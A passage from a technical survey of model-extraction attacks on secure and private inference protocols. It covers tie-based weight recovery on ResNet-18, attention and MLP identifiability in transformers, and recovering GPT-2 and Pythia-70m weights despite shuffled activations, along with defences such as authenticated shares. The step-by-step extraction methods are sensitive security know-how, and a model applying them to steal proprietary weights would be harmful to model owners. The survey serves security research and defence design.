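The test starts from a tie, a setting in which two classes share the highest logit. To find one, the client tries random shifts until two of them produce different labels, then repeatedly halves the interval between them, keeping the half in which the label changes. At a tie, even a slight disturbance to the logits can determine the label. To check whether the tie still holds, the client adds a tiny amount to each of the two logits in separate queries. If the tie is intact, each query returns the class whose logit was raised. If something has disturbed the logits, at least one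 of the two checks will almost certainly fail.

The client then applies pairs of shifts that cancel each other for as long as the target neuron stays active. For a neuron with a positive pre-activation $z$, it subtracts $\eta$ before the ReLU and adds $\eta$ after it. The result is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\eta)+\eta=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } \eta\le z,\\ \eta & \text{if } \eta> z.\end{cases}$$

Suppose $z$ is 4. With $\eta = 3$, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, and adding 3 restores the 4, so the rest of the network is unaffected and the tie holds. With $\eta = 6$, the ReLU receives −2 and returns 0, and adding 6 gives 6 instead of 4, which breaks the tie. The client can find that $z$ is 4 by narrowing down the largest $\eta$ that preserves the tie, without seeing any logits.

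Negative pre-activations need only one shift, applied before the ReLU. If $z$ is −1, adding 0.5 leaves the neuron off and changes nothing, but adding 1.5 turns it on and breaks the tie. The tie breaks once the shift exceeds 1, so $z$ is −1. To decide which procedure to use, the client first subtracts 1 from the pre-activation without compensating for it. If the tie remains, the neuron was already off.

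The idea comes from "safe-error" attacks on security hardware, in which an attacker causes a fault and observes only whether the result changes. It suits deep networks because two shifts that cancel have no effect on any later layer. The client doesn't need to know the later weights or calculate backwards through them, so errors don't build up with depth.

Once the client can measure pre-activations, it can find the weights as before. It silences the neurons that feed a layer, measures the biases, then sets one input at a time to a non-zero value and measures again. Chen and Fan adapt this procedure to three features of image classifiers:

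- A convolution applies the same small grid of weights at many positions in an image. They space the non-zero inputs so that one weight determines many pre-activations at once, and shift all of these together. The larger combined effect makes the boundary easier to locate.
- A max-pooling step keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. They add a large negative shift to the target's neighbours so that the target is always the largest.
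- The last layer has no ReLU after it, so the cancelling shifts are unavailable. The client instead shifts the logits until two classes tie, which reveals the difference between their biases or weights. As with softmax probabilities, differences are all that anyone can learn from labels.

In a test on a PyTorch implementation of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, the attack took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter. At this rate, recovering the whole network would take about 536 million queries. The mean relative error was $4.35\times10^{-5}$ for the weights, or about 0.004 percent, and $6.68\times10^{-6}$ for the biases.

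The figure of 45.8 is plausible because a label gives little information. Each test of a tie has a yes-or-no answer, and locating a number to about one part in 23,000 takes roughly 15 such answers. Each test takes up to two queries, and the client needs more queries to find ties and signs. If the client received all the logits of a 1,000-class network, the Muse rate would be a thousandth of a query per parameter.

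At one second per query, 536 million queries would take 17 years. But the layers don't depend on one another, so many clients can share the work, as Chen and Fan point out. A thousand clients running in parallel would need about six days, though a provider could probably notice that much traffic.

The errors in the weights tended to be larger in layers closer to the output, except for the last layer. Chen and Fan think this is probably because a disturbance in these layers sometimes moves the two tied logits by almost the same amount, so the tie appears to hold when it should have broken. They suggest repeating the measurement from a different tie. They also expect the attack to work with other piecewise linear activation functions, such as leaky ReLU, and with SiLU if the client pushes its input into the range where SiLU is nearly linear. Their experiment didn't cover these cases.

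### How a server can detect shifts

Both attacks work because the server can't tell an altered value from a genuine one. *Authenticated shares* remove this weakness. In the scheme Xu and colleagues describe, the server picks a secret random number $\alpha$, and every hidden value $x$ has a tag, $\alpha x$. The protocol splits the value and the tag each into two random-looking parts, called shares, and the client and server hold one share of each. If the client adds $\beta$ to its share of $x$, it must also add $\alpha\beta$ to its share of the tag to keep the two consistent, and it has to guess that amount because it doesn't know $\alpha$.

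Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at the prime 101, $x$ is 4 and $\alpha$ is 5, so the tag is 20. If the client changes $x$ from 4 to 9, the tag must change from 20 to 45. The client knows it added 5 to $x$ but not which of the 101 possible changes to the tag will match, so its chance of passing is 1 in 101. Real protocols use much larger primes. With the 44-bit prime in SIMC 2.0, the chance for one altered value is at most $2^{-43}$, or about one in nine trillion.

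The server checks the tags after the whole computation and releases the output only if they match. This defeats SEEK because the tags fail to match whether or not a pair of shifts cancels, and the client never gets the label it would need to tell the two cases apart.

Authentication takes a lot of computing and communication. In a linear layer, $W(\alpha x) = \alpha(Wx)$, so the tags stay valid if the server multiplies both the values and the tags by $W$. This doubles the multiplications on encrypted data. The non-linear steps are harder because a ReLU's output needs a new tag, and neither side may see that output. Xu and colleagues estimate that the Muse protocol uses at least 15 times the resources of DELPHI, a similar protocol designed for clients that follow the rules. They attribute almost 99 percent of Muse's communication to the non-linear layers.

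Later protocols are cheaper. SIMC, which Chandran, Gupta and colleagues published in 2022, redesigned the non-linear step and runs at least four times faster than Muse overall. SIMC 2.0 goes further by using the fact that a ReLU multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. It confines the most expensive cryptography to choosing between the two, and does the multiplication with a lighter method. Xu and colleagues measured both on classifiers for small images, over a local network:

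| Network | Time per inference, SIMC | Time per inference, SIMC 2.0 | Data sent, SIMC | Data sent, SIMC 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.1 s | 35.0 s | 4.27 GB | 3.04 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 434.8 s | 111.3 s | 29.50 GB | 21.00 GB |
| ResNet-101 | 802.3 s | 186.5 s | 46.13 GB | 31.85 GB |

The reported speed-ups suggest that inference with protection against a dishonest client no longer takes many times as long as it does with DELPHI. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different papers and DELPHI is not the fastest protocol of its kind. For language models, even a small extra slowdown would matter. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* estimated in 2024 that a model with seven billion parameters would need about six and a half minutes and 240 GB of communication to produce its first token, with the best protocol then available and an honest client.

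Authenticated shares prevent the client from writing activations but not from reading them. In the faster protocols that Li and colleagues examine, authentication tags could stop the client from returning false values, but the client would still have the input-output pairs it needs to solve for the weights.

### Other ways to limit what a client can write

A cheaper check is available when the server knows exactly which linear step the other party should have computed. Jain and colleagues use one for the language model split between a secure server and an untrusted machine. The untrusted machine should multiply a masked vector $\tilde a$ by its matrix $W^{\mathcal D}$. Before the inference begins, the server picks a secret random vector $z$ and computes $v = z^\top W^{\mathcal D}$. When the machine returns a result $\tilde y$, the server tests whether

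$$z^\top \tilde y = v\tilde a.$$

A correct result always passes, and a wrong one passes only if its error is perpendicular to $z$, which has a probability of $1/p$ when the arithmetic wraps around at a prime $p$. With $k$ random vectors, the probability falls to $1/p^k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each test takes 8,192 multiplications, while repeating the machine's work takes almost 17 million. Jain and colleagues prove these bounds but report no measurements of the computation required. The check covers only the linear step, which is enough in their design because the server computes the non-linear functions itself.

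The server can also keep the client out of all intermediate steps by using fully homomorphic encryption to run the whole network on encrypted data. The client then sends one message and receives one answer. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) lists resistance to layer-by-layer extraction among the advantages of this approach. Its drawbacks include heavy computation and, in many systems, replacing the ReLU with a polynomial such as the square.

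Xue and colleagues also add random noise to the logits to hinder clients who search for inputs that fool the classifier. They don't test the noise against weight recovery, but it would probably be a weak defence if a client could shift activations and see logits. The noise in their experiments has a standard deviation of 0.1. A client that probes the last layer with $t = 1{,}000$ would divide the noise by 1,000, leaving a typical error of about 0.00014 in each weight. One of their refinements gives the noise a non-zero average, but that average would cancel when the client subtracts one reading from another. The noise would hamper SEEK more because it would break ties at random.

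A different gap arises when the protocol lets the client supply an activation as its input. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, for example, the client runs the model's public first layers itself. Authenticated shares don't help here because they protect a value only once it enters the protocol. The paper proposes a proof that the vector came from real tokens, which would stop the client from using unit vectors. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{27}$ sequences, a minute fraction of the possible vectors in a layer with thousands of entries, so a client limited to real text would almost certainly never find a sequence that produces a unit vector.

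*Gecko* (2026) proposes a similar division for encrypted inference, in which the user runs a public encoder and submits its output to a private predictor. Its threat model assumes that users submit true encodings and excludes vectors they choose themselves, so its security analysis doesn't cover a client that probes the predictor with unit vectors.

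## How does the method carry over to a transformer?

A transformer carries one vector for each token through a stack of *blocks*. Each block first adds to the vector the output of an *attention* layer, which brings in information from other tokens. It then adds the output of an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately. In most recent models, a normalisation step rescales the input to each of these two parts. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into logits for the next token.

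An attention layer has several *heads* that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ by three matrices to get a query vector $W_Qx_i$, a key vector $W_Kx_i$ and a value vector $W_Vx_i$. (Query vectors have nothing to do with the queries a caller makes.) To update the token at position $N$, the head computes a score for each token in the sequence, or in most language models for each token up to $N$. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

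$$s_i = \frac{(W_Qx_N)\cdot(W_Kx_i)}{\sqrt r},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Here $r$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. The head's output is the weighted average $\sum_i a_iW_Vx_i$. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. The scores and the softmax contain no trained weights of their own, so every weight in attention belongs to a linear layer.

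The language model BERT-base has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, token vectors with 768 entries, query vectors with 64 entries, and 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP (Cirrincione, 2026, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*).

### What each part must expose

A caller can solve for a matrix if the interface exposes the matrix's input and output vectors. In the table, $d$ is the number of entries in a token vector and $m$ is the number of hidden neurons in the MLP.

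| Matrix | Vector going in | Vector coming out | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | normalised token vector | query, key and value vectors | $d$ |
| Attention output | joined outputs of the heads | attention's correction | usually $d$ |
| Plain MLP, first | normalised token vector | hidden pre-activations | $d$ |
| Plain MLP, second | hidden activations | MLP's correction | $m$ |
| Gated MLP, gate and up | normalised token vector | two vectors of pre-activations | $d$ |
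| Gated MLP, down | product of the two branches | MLP's correction | $m$ |
| Final projection | last normalised vector | logits | $d$ |

The second matrix of the MLP usually has the most inputs of any layer. At BERT-base's size, 3,073 well-spread pairs are enough for every matrix in the table, and seven requests of 500 tokens would supply that many. The final projection is the one part of a commercial language model that researchers have largely recovered from the model's outputs alone.

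These counts assume that activations deep in the network vary enough, although the caller chooses only the network's input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the activations almost always do in ordinary fully connected networks. If the number of inputs exceeds the largest width, almost any choice of inputs determines almost any setting of the weights. The paper uses the algorithm from the earlier sections and shows that fewer inputs aren't enough in general.

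The theorem requires a smooth, one-to-one activation function, meaning one that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but ReLU, GELU and SiLU do not. If the interface exposes the pre-activations, the function doesn't need to be inverted, but the proof also uses the one-to-one condition to show that the inputs stay distinct from layer to layer.

Some interfaces might show the attention weights but not the query and key vectors. Taking logarithms still gives linear equations:

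$$\ln\frac{a_i}{a_j} = x_N^\top M(x_i-x_j),\qquad M=\frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt r}.$$

The unknowns are now the $d^2$ entries of $M$, so the caller learns the product of the two matrices but not the matrices themselves.

Gated MLPs, common in recent language models, need more care. They compute

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_gx)\odot(W_ux),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and then multiply $h$ by a third matrix. If the interface shows $W_gx$ and $W_ux$, all three matrices are ordinary linear systems. If it shows only $h$, each entry mixes a gate weight and an up weight, and the equations are no longer linear.

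A caller who can write the vector $x$ can still separate the two. Suppose that a hidden neuron has gate weight $g$ and up weight $u$ on entry $j$, and that the layer has no biases. Writing $te_j$ and then $-te_j$ gives the readings

$$h_+ = t^2gu\,\sigma(tg),\qquad h_- = t^2gu\,\sigma(-tg),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Their ratio is $e^{tg}$ and their sum is $t^2gu$. With $t=1$ and readings of 5.285 and 0.715, the ratio is about 7.39, so $g$ is 2, and the sum is 6, so $u$ is 3. A layer of width $d$ takes $2d$ queries. If either weight is zero, both readings are zero, and the caller has to write to a second entry at the same time to find out which.

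### Normalisation layers

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a trained *gain*, and LayerNorm adds a trained shift:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)+\epsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)+\epsilon}}.$$

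The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and prevents division by zero.

Suppose the caller can read the vector before normalisation but not after it. The division involves no secret weights, so the caller can compute the rescaled vector $\hat x$ and lacks only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The next linear layer then gives

$$W(\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta)+b = \bigl(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\bigr)\hat x + (W\beta+b).$$

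A gain followed by a matrix is again a linear layer, with a merged matrix and a merged bias. A gain of 2 followed by a weight of 3 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 6, so the caller can solve for the merged values and set all the gains in the copy to 1. The copy is functionally equivalent, but to find the original gains, the caller would have to see the vector between the gain and the matrix.

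LayerNorm also makes the entries of $\hat x$ sum to zero. The inputs to the next layer therefore never vary along one particular direction, so $d$ well-spread pairs are enough instead of $d+1$.

Normalisation has a larger effect on a caller who writes the vector. RMSNorm turns $te_j$ into $\sqrt d\,e_j$ (times the gain) for any positive $t$ that isn't tiny. At $d=4{,}096$, the entry in position $j$ is 64 whether the caller wrote 1 or 1,000. The caller can therefore no longer make rounding errors negligible by choosing a very large $t$, and two written vectors that differ only in length give the same equations. LayerNorm turns $te_j$ into a vector with $\sqrt{d-1}$ in position $j$ and $-1/\sqrt{d-1}$ everywhere else. The caller knows these values too, so the equations are still easy to solve. Writing the zero vector still gives the merged bias under either kind of normalisation.

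### Layers with many experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many MLPs, called *experts*. A small *router* scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A token gives equations only for the experts that process it, so the caller needs enough pairs for each expert.

Suppose a layer has 64 experts, sends each token to two of them and uses them equally often. Each expert then receives one token in 32. If an expert's widest matrix has width 4,096, the caller needs about 131,000 token positions to collect 4,097 pairs for each expert. In practice, the total depends on the least used expert. If that expert receives one token in 10,000, the caller needs about 41 million positions.

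The router is usually a linear layer, so a caller who can read its scores can recover it like any other matrix and then calculate which experts any vector will go to. With write access, the caller can look for vectors that reach a rarely used expert. Small changes to such a vector normally don't change the router's choice, so the caller can make as many independent inputs as needed. But those inputs are nearly equal, which makes the recovered weights less accurate. An interface that lets the caller override the router avoids this problem.

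A mixture-of-experts layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight from the router and adds up the results. If the interface exposes these weights and the experts' hidden activations, but only the sum of the outputs, that sum is still linear in the experts' last matrices. The caller must then solve for all the experts together, in a linear system whose width is the total number of hidden neurons in the layer.

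### Different attention weights, same output

Reordering the heads of an attention layer, along with their parts of $W_O$, leaves its output unchanged, just as reordering hidden neurons does in an ordinary network. Each head also has two larger families of symmetries, which Sarangi and colleagues state. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrices $A$ and $S$, the replacements

$$W_Q\to AW_Q,\quad W_K\to A^{-\top}W_K\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_V\to SW_V,\quad W_O^{(h)}\to W_O^{(h)}S^{-1}$$

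have no effect on the output. Here $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the output matrix that multiplies head $h$. The first replacement works because the score depends only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and the second because the head's contribution depends only on $W_O^{(h)}W_V$. These families are larger than the rescaling of a ReLU layer because attention has no non-linear function between the two matrices of either pair.

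Each family has $r^2$ free numbers. In BERT-base, this adds up to 8,192 per head and 98,304 per layer, or about 4 percent of a layer's 2.36 million attention weights. A caller who can read the query, key and value vectors and the joined head outputs recovers the original four matrices. With less access, the caller may recover only the two products, but can still get a working copy by factoring each one in any convenient way.

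*Rotary position encoding*, which many recent language models use, restricts the first family. It splits each query and key vector into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The score between positions $N$ and $i$ becomes

$$\frac{(W_Qx_N)^\top R_{i-N}(W_Kx_i)}{\sqrt r},$$

where $R_t$ is the matrix that performs all the rotations for a distance of $t$ tokens. A change $A$ now preserves the scores only if $AR_t=R_tA$ at every distance. An $A$ that mixes entries from different pairs fails this test, because those pairs rotate at different rates. Within a pair, the caller can still rotate the query and key by the same extra angle, and multiply the query's entries by some number while dividing the key's by it. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or $r$ in total. For $r=128$, the freedom falls from 16,384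 numbers to 128.

The rotations don't affect the value and output matrices, so the second family is unchanged. A caller who reads query and key vectors after the rotation can usually undo it, because the rotation rates are normally a public part of the design.

### When only the vectors between blocks are visible

Now suppose the interface hides everything inside a block and shows only the vectors that go in and come out. The simplest request contains a single token. Its only attention weight is 1, whatever the query and key matrices are, so the attention layer multiplies the normalised vector $x$ by one fixed matrix:

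$$\Bigl(\sum_h W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\Bigr)x .$$

If nothing follows the attention layer, the caller can use linear algebra to find the sum of the heads' contributions, but can't tell how much each head contributes. The query and key matrices affect the output only when the request contains at least two different tokens.

Several papers from 2026 prove that such requests can reveal an attention layer's weights. In these papers, the caller can submit any vectors, including ones no real token would produce, which amounts to write access at the block's input. A whole sequence counts as one query, so the counts below are of requests, not token positions. The models have no position encoding.

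*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) starts with one attention head whose output is a single number. The model's parameters are a $d\times d$ matrix $W$, which gives the scores $x_i^\top Wx_N$, and a vector $v$, which turns each token into a number $x_i\cdot v$. One-token requests reveal $v$, and two-token requests reveal $W$.

For example, let $d=2$ and suppose the requests $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ return 4 and 2, so $v=(4,2)$. The caller then submits $(1,1)$ followed by $(1,0)$ and gets 5.5. On their own, the two tokens would return 6 and 4, so the attention weights must be 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio is 3, so the scores differ by $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The tokens differ only in their second entry and the last token is $(1,0)$, so this difference is the entry $W_{21}$. The other entries take one request each, for a total of $d+d^2$ requests. The only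 assumption is that $v$ is not zero, because otherwise the output is zero whatever $W$ is.

Bhattamishra and colleagues extend the result in three ways:

- When the query vectors are short, $W$ has rank at most $r$, and a number of random requests proportional to $rd$ is enough with high probability. At $d=4{,}096$ and $r=128$, $rd$ is about 524,000, while $d^2$ is about 16.8 million.
- When the outputs contain small errors, the caller scales the tokens so that the two scores differ by at most one half. The attention weights then stay away from 0 and 1, where a tiny error in a weight would mean a large error in the score. The errors must still be very small. If $d$ is 1,000, the size of $W$ is at most 10 and no non-zero entry of $v$ is below 0.01, the proof needs outputs correct to about ten decimals to find $W$ within 0.1. Less precise outputs might be enough in practice.
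- When the interface reveals only whether the output is positive, the caller can change the tokens gradually until the answer flips. This recovers $W$ approximately, along with the direction of $v$ but not its length. It requires every entry of $v$ to be clearly different from zero.

When an interface returns whole vectors at every position, Sarangi and colleagues need only $d+1$ requests for a single head. The first $d$ contain one token each and reveal the value-output product. The last contains several affinely independent tokens, and it needs $d+1$ of them to determine every entry of the query-key product. If the value-output product is invertible, the caller can undo it to get the weighted average of the tokens at each position. Because the tokens are affinely independent, only one set of attention weights produces each average, and the logarithms of the ratios between those weights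 give the query-key product. At BERT-base's width, this takes 769 requests instead of 590,592.

The paper's model lets every position attend to every other. In a language model that attends only to earlier tokens, the caller could also submit the long request with its tokens reversed, so that each pair appears in both orders.

### Several heads at once

Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the caller can't always recover the parameters when there are several heads. Suppose two heads have the same $W$. Each token then gets the same attention weight from both heads, so the output depends only on the sum of their vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. If the sum is $(4,2)$, the vectors could be $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, or $(2,1)$ twice, and the caller could not tell the two cases apart with any request. The paper proves that the parameters are unique, apart from the order of the heads, if the heads operate in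 mutually perpendicular subspaces. Its method for finding them also requires the caller to know those subspaces in advance.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, remove the need for this assumption by aiming to recover a functionally equivalent model instead of the original parameters. They merge heads that have the same $W$ by adding their vectors, and discard a merged head if its vector is zero. They prove that the merged version, which computes the same function, is unique apart from the order of the heads. The two papers' results are therefore consistent, because the original parameters are ambiguous when heads have the same $W$, but a functionally equivalent copy can still be recovered. In a trained network, two heads are very unlikely to have exactly the same $W$, so merging would rarely change anything.

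The difficulty is that the caller sees only the sum of all the heads' outputs. Kim and Kim separate them by repeating a token. The request consists of one token $q+u$ followed by $k$ copies of $q$. As $k$ grows, the first token's attention weight falls, at a rate that differs from head to head. Subtracting the output for $q$ alone leaves

$$R(k)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{c_h\rho_h}{k+\rho_h},\qquad \rho_h=e^{u^\top W_hq},\qquad c_h=u\cdot v_h,$$

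where $H$ is the number of heads. The values of $R$ at $k=1,\dots,2H$ determine all the $\rho_h$ and $c_h$. With two heads and

$$R(k)=\frac{2}{k+1}+\frac{12}{k+3},$$

the caller sees about 4, 3.07, 2.5 and 2.11. These four numbers fit only one pair of heads, with $\rho$ equal to 1 and 3 and $c$ equal to 2 and 4.

The caller repeats this for many choices of $u$ and $q$, but each result is an unordered list, so the caller doesn't know which entries in different lists belong to the same head. The caller can match them by also making requests with sums of vectors. Suppose the logarithms of $\rho$ are 1 and 4 for a vector $u_1$, and 2 and 7 for $u_2$. If they are 3 and 11 for $u_1+u_2$, then 1 and 2 belong to the same head, as do 4 and 7, because the other pairing would have given 8 and 6. Once the lists are matched, the remaining steps use only linear algebra.

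If the caller knows $H$ and every output and calculation is exact, the method succeeds with probability one and uses

$$4Hd^2-2H+1$$

requests of at most $2H+1$ tokens. That is about four requests per parameter. One attention layer of BERT-base's size would take 28 million.

The method depends heavily on exact outputs. With 180-digit arithmetic, Kim and Kim recovered every head in all their tests, including models with 8 heads and 132,096 parameters. They then rounded only the outputs to double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, and counted a run as successful if the total error in each head was below 0.01. The method succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with $d=3$ and two heads, in 1 of 100 with four heads, and in none with eight, because the heads' rates of decline are too similar to separate with 16 digits. So although the theorem shows that the outputs contain the information needed to recover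 the heads, the method would not work on a language model that rounds its results. As it stands, the method would also fail with rotary encoding, because copies of the same token at different positions would no longer have equal scores.

Reading the vectors between layers avoids much of this work. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost any weights, $d(2H+1)+1$ suitably chosen requests identify what every layer computes in a stack of attention layers without MLPs or normalisation. At BERT-base's size, that is 19,201 requests for the whole stack, with at most 65 tokens in each.

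### Learning the MLP from its input and output

If the interface also shows the vector between attention and the MLP, the caller can study the MLP on its own. The hidden neurons remain invisible, so the caller has to learn a network with one hidden layer from its inputs and outputs. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives the first method for ReLU networks of this kind whose running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method follows a random line through input space, divides it into short intervals and compares the network's slope in different intervals. The differences supply candidate neurons, and a linear regression combines them into a copy of the network.

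The copy has a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs, but it needn't have the original weights. Chen and colleagues show why with three neurons:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2a-\delta).$$

This function is zero everywhere except for a small bump between $a$ and $a+\delta$. A caller who doesn't know $a$ must try inputs about $\delta$ apart to find the bump, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of queries can guarantee exact recovery of every ReLU network. A caller who could read the three pre-activations would need only two different inputs.

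Exact recovery is possible under extra assumptions. Bhattamishra and colleagues point to a 2019 algorithm by Milli and colleagues that requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent. As Kim and Kim note, a network with more hidden neurons than inputs can't meet that condition, and an MLP in a transformer typically has about four times as many hidden neurons as inputs.

If the interface hides the vector between attention and the MLP, the caller must untangle the two. Bhattamishra and colleagues do this for one layer with a single head and a ReLU MLP without biases. The caller submits a sequence $X$ and then $-X$, in which every entry has the opposite sign. The scores stay the same because both vectors in each product change sign, so the attention output simply changes sign too. For any number $z$,

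$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z,$$

so subtracting the second response from the first removes the ReLU and leaves attention followed by a linear map. The caller can then recover $W$ as before, with twice as many requests, provided that the combined linear map is not zero. One-token requests bypass the attention weights and leave a ReLU network for a separate algorithm to learn.

The same identity holds for GELU and SiLU, so this step would also work for plain MLPs that use them. It would still work even though the block adds each correction to the token vector, because that addition is linear. It would not work with a normalisation step between attention and the MLP, because the division makes the result non-linear again. It would also fail for a gated MLP, because its two branches both change sign.

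Kim and Kim extend the approach to several heads and construct an equivalent ReLU MLP without a separate learning algorithm. They assume, among other conditions, that no two hidden neurons have proportional weight vectors and that every combination of active and inactive neurons produces a different overall slope. The method finishes after a finite number of requests, but the theorem gives no upper bound on that number. The resulting MLP may need up to $2m+2$ hidden neurons to reproduce an original that has $m$.

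For smooth activation functions such as SiLU, Sarangi and colleagues prove that final outputs on almost any $2q+1$ inputs distinguish any two networks that compute different functions, where $q$ is the number of parameters. The theorem covers gated MLPs but provides no way to find the weights. A gated MLP with token vectors of 4,096 entries and 11,000 hidden neurons has about 135 million weights, so the theorem requires about 270 million inputs. If the interface exposed the hidden vectors and the layers had no biases, 11,000 well-spread pairs would be enough to solve for all three matrices.

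## Does it work in experiments, and does disguising the activations stop it?

So far, the caller has received each activation's entries in their true order. A server can hide that order by shuffling the entries before the caller sees them. In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested weight recovery against this defence on two small language models.

The protocols studied save time on the non-linear steps by giving the client the activations, so a softmax, GELU or LayerNorm takes two rounds of communication instead of dozens. These steps still work on shuffled activations. GELU treats each entry separately, so the client can apply it to a shuffled vector and the server can restore the order afterwards. Softmax and LayerNorm also use a sum or average over all the entries, which doesn't depend on their order. The server draws a new random order for every layer and every query. It shuffles and unshuffles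 on its own machine, so the defence adds no communication.

The designers of these protocols argued that nobody could guess the order. A token vector in Pythia-70m, one of the two models, has 512 entries, which can be ordered in more than $10^{1166}$ ways. The designers also found almost no correlation between the shuffled activations and the originals. Without a common order, the client can't set up the linear system, because the first entries of two readings usually belong to different neurons.

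### Matching nearly equal activations

But a shuffle changes only the positions of the values. Suppose that two queries produce almost the same activation and the client receives

$$(0.52,\,-1.30,\,2.07)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2.0701,\,0.5199,\,-1.3002).$$

The client can easily see which entries belong together, so it can rearrange the second vector to match the first without knowing which neuron produced 0.52. After it has done this for thousands of queries, all the readings are in the same order, but the client still doesn't know which neuron each position corresponds to.

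Li and colleagues choose the pairing with the smallest total squared difference, using a standard method for assignment problems. Because each entry is a single number, sorting both vectors from smallest to largest gives the same pairing. Mistakes happen when two entries of a vector are closer together than the differences between queries.

Nearly equal activations are hard to get by changing the text, because changing even one token usually changes the activations a lot. A client that follows the protocol also can't adjust the activations directly. Li and colleagues instead use the protocol's rounding errors. Secure inference stores numbers with a fixed number of binary digits after the point, often 18. Multiplying two such numbers gives 36 digits after the point, so the protocol must cut the result back to 18, and the usual fast methods sometimes get the last digit wrong at random. The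 error is only $2^{-18}$, or about 0.000004, but it makes the activations slightly different each time the same prompt is run. The client can therefore get nearly equal activations by repeating one prompt. The server never sees the prompts, so it can't tell that they are identical.

The common order remains unknown, but the client doesn't need it. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the matrices that put a layer's input and output into the orders the client sees. Leaving out the bias, the client has $Px$ and $QWx$, and since

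$$QWx = (QWP^{-1})(Px),$$

solving the linear system gives $QWP^{-1}$, which is $W$ with its rows and columns reordered. The client applies the non-linear function $g$ itself, so the next layer's input is also in the order $Q$. If $R$ is the order of that layer's output, its recovered matrix is $RW_2Q^{-1}$. Running the two recovered layers in sequence gives

$$RW_2Q^{-1}\,g(QWP^{-1}Px)=RW_2\,g(Wx).$$

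The unknown $Q$ has cancelled out. This is the reordering symmetry of the first section, applied at every layer.

### The test on Pythia-70m and GPT-2

The widest layers of Pythia-70m and GPT-2 have widths of 2,048 and 3,072. Roughly that many queries would be enough in principle, but Li and colleagues used 16 times as many because nearly equal inputs make the solution to the linear system inaccurate. That gives 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m. For GPT-2 the paper prints 49,512, but 16 times 3,072 is 49,152, so two digits were probably swapped. They estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar for either model at OpenAI's prices for ordinary text generation, though encrypted inference would presumably cost more.

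They ran the test with 14, 16 and 18 binary digits after the point. The table gives the average number of entries the matching placed correctly for the input and output of the first MLP matrix in one block of each model.

| Vector | Entries | Correct, 14 digits | Correct, 16 digits | Correct, 18 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, input | 512 | 508 | 511 | 512 |
| Pythia-70m, output | 2,048 | 1,996 | 2,040 | 2,046 |
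| GPT-2, input | 768 | 756 | 766 | 766 |
| GPT-2, output | 3,072 | 3,052 | 3,066 | 3,070 |

Li and colleagues report mismatch rates below 2 percent in all cases, but their figures include two slightly higher rates at 14 digits, the larger being 2.5 percent for Pythia-70m's output vector. The mismatched values were close to the correct ones, so the mean squared error of the matched vectors was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$.

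In most cases, the recovered weights differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01, after allowing for the reordering. The errors were larger for GPT-2 than for Pythia-70m, and generally larger in the second MLP matrix, which has four times as many inputs as the first. Weights in such models are usually a few tenths or smaller, so an error of 0.01 is not negligible.

The method needs activations similar enough to match but different enough to give independent equations. More digits improve the matching but make the equations more alike, which is why 14 digits sometimes gave more accurate weights than 18, despite more mismatches. The cut-off on the condition number involves a similar compromise. Li and colleagues tried values from $10^5$ to $10^9$ on one layer of Pythia-70m. Raising the cut-off at first reduced the error because it kept more information, but raising it further increased the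 error because it let in more numerical noise. They used $10^7$ throughout.

### How good were the recovered models?

Li and colleagues also measured the recovered models' *perplexity* on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better.

| Version of the model | Perplexity, Pythia-70m | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
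|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered, then fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

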